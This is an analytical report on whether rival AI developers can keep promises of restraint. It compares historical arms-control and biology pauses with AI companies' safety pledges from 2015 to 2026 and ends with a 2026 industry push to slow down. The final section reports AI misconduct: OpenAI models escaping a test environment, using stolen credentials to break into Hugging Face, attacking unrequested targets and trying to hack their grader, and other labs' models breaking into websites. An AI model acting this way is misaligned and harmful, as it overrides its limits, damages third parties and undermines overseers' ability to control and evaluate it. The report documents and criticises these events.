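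The Council suggests extending launch notifications to China as a first step. More ambitiously, the United States, Russia and China could all voluntarily observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Lewis thinks China probably would not exceed this limit even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. If so, China would give up little by agreeing, although the three countries would still need some way to check each other's compliance.

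### A research pause that held and a norm that one scientist broke

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria altered this way might spread disease, and in July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on only the experiments that seemed most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

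Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violation came to light. Violations would have been risky, however, because few laboratories could do the work and publishing a forbidden result would have exposed the breach.

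The pause proposed in Berg's letter was also short. It was to last until an international conference could assess the dangers, and the conference took place at Asilomar, California, seven months later. Participants recommended stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these into formal guidelines in 1976. Scientists had to give up very little permanently, and they knew roughly when they could start again.

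Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, soon breached the guidelines by accident. In 1977 they discovered that they had cloned a rat insulin gene using a carrier that did not yet have final approval. By their own account, they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The incident caused a scandal, but the guidelines stayed in force. Giving up the result resembles the penance that restores cooperation under contrite tit for tat.

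Commercial rivalry had barely begun during the moratorium. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and one of the technique's inventors co-founded Genentech in 1976. A seven-month pause would have cost companies more if several had already been competing to sell products, as AI developers are now.

A deliberate breach tested the norm against creating gene-edited children. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit called it irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until scientists resolved the safety problems and society reached broad agreement. No treaty or inspections backed their statement. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several scientists in China and the United States had known of his plans but not made them public, so most of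 the field learned of the breach only after the births.

Other scientists condemned He almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later added a specific ban to its criminal law. Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium in March 2019, but governments did not agree on one. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said that year that he also wanted to edit embryos for pregnancies, but he met opposition at home and did not go ahead. The organizers of an international summit in 2023 still called the practice unacceptable.

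The norm survived partly because He Jiankui's breach gained him nothing that rivals felt they had to match. A government was also willing to punish him, and the punishment fell on him alone, as Farrell and Maskin recommend based on their models. By contrast, a developer that secretly trained a stronger AI model would have a valuable product, and its rivals might respond by racing to catch up.

### What separates the recoveries from the failures

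| | Verification | Parties | Shared fright | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Own instruments, poor for underground tests | 3 | Cuban missile crisis | Treaty without underground tests, signed by all three |
| Warships | Exchanged figures and intelligence | 5 | None | Weaker limits without Japan, then a naval race |
| American and Russian nuclear forces | Inspections until 2020 | 2 | War in Ukraine, which divided them | No new limits by December 2026 |
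| Recombinant DNA | None, but a small and open field | Scientists in many countries | Fear of the new bacteria, before the pause | Guidelines that replaced the pause |
| Gene-edited children | None | Scientists in many countries | Outrage at the births | The same norm, with tougher law in China |

Good verification did not guarantee success. New START had the strictest checks and still expired, while the DNA moratorium had none and held. Checks can reassure a government that suspects cheating, but they cannot satisfy one that wants a larger share, as Japan did, or one that worries about a country outside the agreement, as the United States does now. Even so, the nuclear powers could not have returned to restraint in 1963 without terms that each could check for itself.

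The number of parties does not explain the outcomes either, because restraint returned among three countries but not between two. Whether an outsider is strong enough to upset the balance seems to matter more. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate French and Chinese tests because France and China were far behind them. China's arsenal is now larger, which gives the American government a reason to refuse limits that apply only to the United States and Russia.

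The Cuban missile crisis was the only shared scare that helped arms control, and others made matters worse. The Berlin crisis of 1961 also raised the danger of nuclear war, but the Soviet Union broke the nuclear test moratorium in the middle of it. One possible reason is that Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban crisis through a bargain in which both gave way, so each had recent evidence that the other would keep a deal. An accident might bring AI developers together, as some may hope, but it might also make them more suspicious of each other.

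The 1963 test ban treaty, a narrower successor to an earlier agreement, worked. It left out underground tests but kept all three original parties. The 1936 naval treaty was also a narrower successor, but it failed. It still covered naval building, with looser limits, but no longer included Japan, the country most likely to build. If AI developers cannot restore a whole agreement, this comparison favours dropping the clauses they cannot agree on or check before considering an agreement without a major rival.

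### Five chosen cases and 488 exits

Five well-known cases cannot establish a rule. Even if each of the four factors had only two possible values, they could combine in 16 ways, and five cases can cover at most five of those. The factors also occur together. In 1963 a scare, a narrower treaty text and two completed series of tests all favoured an agreement, so we cannot tell whether all three were needed.

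The result also depends on what counts as recovery. The 1963 treaty restored the halt to atmospheric tests, but the moratorium had covered underground tests as well. If recovery must include both, it took until 1996, when governments opened a comprehensive ban for signature, and is still incomplete because the United States has not ratified that ban.

Larger samples exist for international organizations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits from 534 organizations since 1914, including 387 voluntary withdrawals up to 2022. About half of the countries that withdrew later returned. The United States, for example, left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, in 1983 and returned 20 years later, then left again in 2018 and returned after five years.

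Countries were more likely to leave international organizations when their power was declining or their preferences had moved away from those of other members. They were no more likely to leave organizations with strong enforcement, which is some evidence against the worry that strict terms drive members away. About 90 percent of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal. Most organizations require six months to a year of notice, which gives a country time to bargain. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and stayed.

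A member's withdrawal does not usually destroy an international organization. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt a general link between withdrawal and organizational death in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, but in later work they find that a founding member's departure raises the risk. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that several departures close together are also dangerous, because they suggest problems that members cannot fix from within.

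The finding that half of the states that withdraw later return probably makes recovery look easier than it would be for AI developers. It covers only organizations with at least three member states, a permanent staff and regular meetings, which excludes the test moratorium, the INF Treaty and New START. A country that leaves UNESCO gains no weapons lead that it would have to give up to return, and even so, some countries stayed away for decades. Even the 23 months that the nuclear powers took to restore cooperation would span several generations of AI models.

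Members that stay in a treaty also keep its organization running, so a country that leaves can rejoin if it changes its mind. When one of only two parties leaves, both have to negotiate again from the beginning. An agreement among several AI developers could avoid this if it had its own staff and the remaining members kept meeting after one left.

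## What AI companies promised each other and the public, 2015 to mid-2026

AI companies have made most of their promises about restraint in documents that they wrote and can change on their own, whereas a government that leaves a treaty usually has to give notice under rules it agreed with others. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers these voluntary commitments the weakest in design, but includes them because they are the rules that apply in practice to the most capable systems.

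### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organization. In 2018 it published a charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

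OpenAI added that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a company that meant this would have low enmity, because it would mind a rival's success much less than a disaster. With µ = 2 and five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

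A rival could hardly rely on the promise, though, because OpenAI never defined "value-aligned" and kept the power to decide who qualified. To act on the clause, OpenAI would have to tell its investors and staff that it was losing and that a competitor was careful enough to deserve their help.

In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the charter's clause on ceasing to compete as part of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) left the clause out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead wrote that he expected periods when the company would "need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This could cover a joint slowdown by several rivals, which the charter did not mention, but it does not specify what would trigger the collaboration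 or oblige OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside, and describes its rivalry with Anthropic, by then valued at about as much as OpenAI. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work, but late that month its website still carried the charter, including the clause about stepping aside. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the promise is still in force. Altman promised in *Our principles* to be open about how and why such principles change, but did not mention the clause.

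Competition may explain the omission, but so may Altman's stated aims. His first principle is to keep power from concentrating in a few hands, and Desmarais quotes a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should have. A promise to put OpenAI's resources behind a single leading project fits badly with that view.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a public, verifiable six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. No lab paused, and by July the White House's examples of current frontier models included Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2, both released after the letter. The letter did not specify who would judge whether a new model was more powerful than GPT-4.

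No developer had promised to stop, so none broke a promise by continuing. The letter also did little to change what developers expected of each other, because tens of thousands of signatures from outsiders were almost no evidence of how the few companies that mattered would act.

Paul Berg's 1974 letter on recombinant DNA was more likely to succeed because researchers were asking their own colleagues for a narrow pause with a foreseeable end.

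### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and report publicly on what their models can do.

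The July text covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models that the text didn't cover. The September text widened the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The White House created no way to check compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check it using what each company had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two researchers scored every company independently. The two agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company score was 53 percent.

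| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes fit 17 percent.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, while nine showed that they shared information with other companies.

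The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognize them. Half the companies made no models that generate images or sound, and mostly passed automatically. The eight that did make them still averaged 84 percent.

A company could score low without breaking a promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores can also overstate how well a company behaved, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

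The wording also makes breaches hard to establish. The companies promised to "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams and protecting children, but there is no clear point at which a company would have failed to do that.

### The deadline set in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would explain how the company would test its models for severe risks and what it would do if it found them. This promise was easier to check than earlier ones.

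According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks of this kind before the commitments. Four more companies later joined the commitments, bringing the total to 20. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, so at least eight signatories had missed the deadline.

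The number then seems to have stopped rising. That November, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still gave it as "at least 12". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.

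The deadline probably influenced the companies that complied. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that more than half of the frameworks dated from 2025. If these are the same frameworks METR counted in March, most of the 2025 ones must have appeared within weeks of the Paris summit. But the promise was easy to keep, because each company chose the content of its own framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies set capability thresholds at which a model would need stronger protection. Nvidia and Cohere focused more on risks in particular uses of AI than on catastrophe.

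### Clauses that let safeguards fall

Some frameworks also cover what a company may do if a rival behaves badly. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to address the possibility of another developer releasing a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", according to the text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

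OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's reason is that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce that danger. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, refusing them to OpenAI's users prevents less harm. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls this a judgement of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. It describes the approach as generally sensible, but examines what happens when competitors' models become the baseline.

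GovAI names six companies whose frameworks make that comparison: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, counting Google DeepMind as Google. A single release by a company outside the Forum could therefore give every member a reason to relax its safeguards.

Risk can build up whenever companies judge their decisions to relax safeguards separately, each against a baseline that earlier releases have already raised. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider's release creates a 10 percent chance of a disaster. Five companies then relax their safeguards in turn, and each accepts a step that adds no more than a fifth to the risk it finds. The first raises the risk to 12 percent and the second to 14.4 percent. After the fifth, the risk is about 25 percent, although each company can truthfully say that its own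 step was small.

OpenAI's last condition sets a floor, but possibly a low one. If its safeguards stopped 95 percent of attacks and the rival's stopped 40 percent, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 41 percent and still be more protective. If the rival later improved to 60 percent, OpenAI would have to exceed that, but it would not have to return to 95 percent.

Such a clause resembles a trigger strategy because the company responds to a rival's conduct by withdrawing its own restraint. It may deter a rival that hopes to gain customers by being the only one with loose safeguards, but it will not deter a developer that never planned to use safeguards. The people whom the weaker safeguards endanger also have no part in the decision. Requiring the company to announce any change helps because others find out sooner and have a chance to object.

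### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, matching capability levels to required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said less directly that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

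The policy had already changed several times. In May 2025, for example, the month Anthropic first activated its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring that level to withstand sophisticated insiders. The level was meant mainly for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic reasoned that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model through an employee. That reasoning may be sound, but a rival could not easily distinguish the change from the gradual erosion described in the first section.

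The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations unilaterally. The new version drops the pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic instead sets public goals, which it calls nonbinding, and issues risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

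Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons:

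- The capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but neither could it show that the risk was high. By the time a long laboratory study ended, stronger models were already available.
- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and had done little about AI safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards. The research organization RAND considers its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

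Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the third level at a reasonable cost. It could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always pass, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a promise, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself.

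How the change affected rivals' incentives depends on which game the developers are playing. In a stag hunt, withdrawing a firm pledge does harm by removing reassurance. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that holds back whatever its rival does gives that rival a reason to race, so a conditional promise is better. Anthropic reasons as if the situation were closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

The new policy makes two conditional commitments, both limited to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads with such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match their safeguards and delay until it has done so. A single secretive competitor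 is enough to prevent the second commitment from applying.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and described this as mostly a clarification. By early July it had revised the new policy four times, which makes it hard for a rival to base its own promises on the text.

### An offer to pause if others do

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that AI might soon be able to design its own successors, and that the world should have the option to slow down. They wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were systems for checking that other leading developers had really done the same.

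Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported doubts about the warning. Anthropic also limited its offer carefully, stating an expectation rather than making a promise, and the offer depended on verification systems that did not exist. The company said it would help develop them but noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

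Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country, the same conditions for all, and agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. They thought one company could pause immediately, but that doing so would mainly change which company was in the lead.

If every developer made the same offer, they could all keep their word either by pausing together or by continuing to race. Such conditional commitments can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if verification works, but someone must still propose a date and terms. Altman had described something similar in April when he wrote of working with other AGI efforts before proceeding. By the end of June, neither company's leaders had publicly named an event that would start a joint pause, though the incidents that began in July soon gave them reason to discuss one.

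### What continued through the quarrels

Less demanding cooperation continued while these promises changed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the highest scores in the study by Wang and colleagues. Membership may have helped them score well, since the Forum publishes technical guidance on meeting such commitments. But the members are also large developers with many public documents, and the commitments suited them better than they suited companies that mostly build on other firms' models.

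OpenAI and Anthropic both remained members of the Forum through a bitter dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its models. On 28 February OpenAI signed a military contract, and some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Anthropic's Claude, as Desmarais recounts.

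Anthropic and OpenAI were also in a dispute around the time they tested each other's models in mid-2025. In early August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service. OpenAI replied that evaluating competitors' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests, and both companies published their results later that month.

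This is only modest evidence of resilience, because the companies had finished the tests before the break became public. By then they gave up little by publishing, and a company that withdrew would have seemed to be hiding its results. Still, Anthropic separated safety testing from commercial use, so a quarrel over commercial use did not have to end the testing. An agreement on restraint could include the same separation.

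Both forms of cooperation also let each side see quickly what it is getting, which a promise to stop training does not.

### Breaches, revisions and the role of competition

If a company openly changes a promise before the promise requires it to do anything, the change is a revision rather than a breach. By that standard, the clearest breach is also the least well known.

| Promise | Judgement | Evidence that would change it |
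|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause | Status unclear, no known breach | Proof that OpenAI considered a careful rival close to AGI and kept competing |
| Six-month pause | No developer had promised one | A private undertaking to pause |
| White House commitments | Breaches possible but unproven | Inspection of what companies did without publishing it |
| Seoul deadline | Breach by at least eight signatories | Frameworks that METR's count missed |
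| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Revision | Proof that it trained or deployed a model without the required safeguards before 24 February 2026 |

A revision can still cause a trust shock. Rivals and the public care about what a company will do when restraint puts it at a disadvantage, and they learn little from a pledge the company can remove just before then. Anthropic announced its revision openly, which at least avoided the deception that did lasting damage to trust in *Promises and Lies*.

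Many people assume that competition caused these changes. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation. But a company has some reason to blame its rivals, because this sounds better than admitting that it found its safeguards too burdensome. The new text is stronger evidence, because it makes delay depend on what competitors do. If ambiguous capability levels had been the whole problem, Anthropic could have written clearer ones and kept the pledge.

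The evidence about other companies is weaker. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the developers that compete hardest at the frontier had the highest scores, so visible compliance does not simply fall as competition increases. Internal records would help, especially if they showed that managers changed a safeguard after a rival's release without new findings about risk. A comparison of companies that faced the same technical problems but different commercial pressure would also help.

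Another test, based on Anthropic's own policy, is what the company does if it gains a clear lead with a highly capable model. If it delays the model until the risk is contained, competition was probably what had kept it from delaying before, but if it releases the model anyway, competition cannot be the full explanation.

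## The attempt to slow down together, July to December 2026

Between July and November 2026, leaders of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace. Two of the developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, postponed some work, but each acted alone and both kept releasing new models.

### A break-in and an open letter

Two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment in July, as the company disclosed that month. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger system that it used for research. According to Fortune (2026), the models found an unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials and other exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

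Since July, Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported incidents in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Some models broke into websites, so far without significant consequences.

Late in July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune that they wanted the companies to have the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support.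 The signers did not want an immediate pause.

A company cannot train frontier models without its researchers, so their letter was better evidence of how developers might act than the 2023 call for a pause, which came mostly from outsiders.

### Nine hours on 12 September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

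In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger AI systems from the weak ones available then. He now thought that an extra year or two of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, slowing down meets the mathematical models' condition that delay helps only if it produces new safety knowledge.

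Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not propose to halt training. Anthropic immediately committed to giving such evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and he wanted those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Huamani and Chan report that he thought an international ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, and that a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to agree on.

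According to Berkowitz, Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, dissented.

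A few days after the agreement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He compared this with the way airlines cooperate on safety standards. Airlines can do that without flying less, so his comparison does not imply that the three companies were discussing a joint slowdown.

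The break-in at Hugging Face could have been a trust shock, since it gave rivals a reason to doubt OpenAI's competence. Amodei instead urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, and said Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. Altman could therefore agree without accepting that OpenAI was uniquely careless.

Politics also pushed the companies towards agreement. The congressional elections were 51 days away, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The fright and the political pressure came at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which mattered more. The companies kept calling for limits after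 the elections, but by then they faced a Congress that the Democrats would control from January 2027.

### The accord with the White House

On 29 September, President Trump's administration and six companies announced the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, although Trump had dismissed warnings of an existential threat from AI and criticized proposals to restrict it. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. The accord covers Musk's company, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but not Amazon, Microsoft or any Chinese developer.

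The administration met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA lists what the White House said they had agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, they will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models.
- By the same day, they will announce a process for keeping models from reaching digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

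The minimum internal standards mentioned in the first section are also due by 31 January. These measures respond directly to incidents like the one in July. But they concern how well a company controls its models, so a company could meet every deadline while developing new models as fast as it can.

### Pauses and releases in the same weeks

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Two months later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They did not put a figure on the cost or say when the pause ended, so rivals cannot tell from this account whether it lasted days or weeks.

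Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no safety incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

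Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, the delay could use up 12 to 23 percent of a lead over China, or nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The real loss should be smaller. UA.News reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to offset part of the delay but far from all of it.

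In October he had claimed a larger sacrifice, writing that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The companies released several models during the same autumn:

| | Restraint | New models |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) |
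| October | Anthropic tells investors that it will delay pretraining | First Gemini 4 models, from mid-October |
| November | Anthropic's pretraining, due this month, moves to January | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November), Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

The dates of the Claude releases come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and those of Google's Gemini models from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Both sources are critical of Amodei. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that OpenAI also kept releasing leading models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they meant to slow their work but not stop it.

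A company that called for a slowdown in September and released a model in November may have trained that model earlier, so the release does not prove that it ignored its own call. Delaying pretraining affects the following year's products. Because of this timing, customers and investors saw few signs of restraint, and the companies kept earning money from new models while they held back. Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it can detect misuse better, which should reduce its revenue sooner than delaying pretraining would.

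### How outsiders could check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks refining them anyway.

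The best evidence that the delay is real comes from Anthropic's share prospectus. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already told investors in the 26 October version that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Securities law is meant to protect investors, but it also makes this claim of restraint more credible, because a false statement in the prospectus could expose Anthropic to legal action. For that reason, even this critic believes that the company postponed something. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors.

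Outside evaluators have begun to provide another check. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup came from AI's help.

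By that estimate, if Anthropic did no work on capabilities for six weeks of a year and kept its doubled speed for the other 46, it would still advance almost 1.8 times as fast as the year before. The estimate compares two years, so it cannot show whether Anthropic has slowed down since September.

The evaluators' access also seems to fall short of what the companies promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes what Anthropic and OpenAI have done but says that neither gives evaluators the full access of an employee. He thinks the promise is hard to keep because even a company with no misconduct to hide has trade secrets to protect.

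Pacing also depends on how quickly safety work advances. Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others. UA.News reports that the company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and trains sensitive models on isolated computers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress lowers the level of danger at which two firms can sustain pacing. These moves could therefore matter more than the six weeks, though they are harder for a rival to observe.

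### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei announced the delay in an essay mainly about legislation. He wanted American law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and safeguards that keep pace with capabilities. UA.News reports that he would let a regulator block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain capability level without adequate protection.

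He proposed that developers limit recursive self-improvement by waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Safety work is exempt, so Anthropic must decide which projects qualify.

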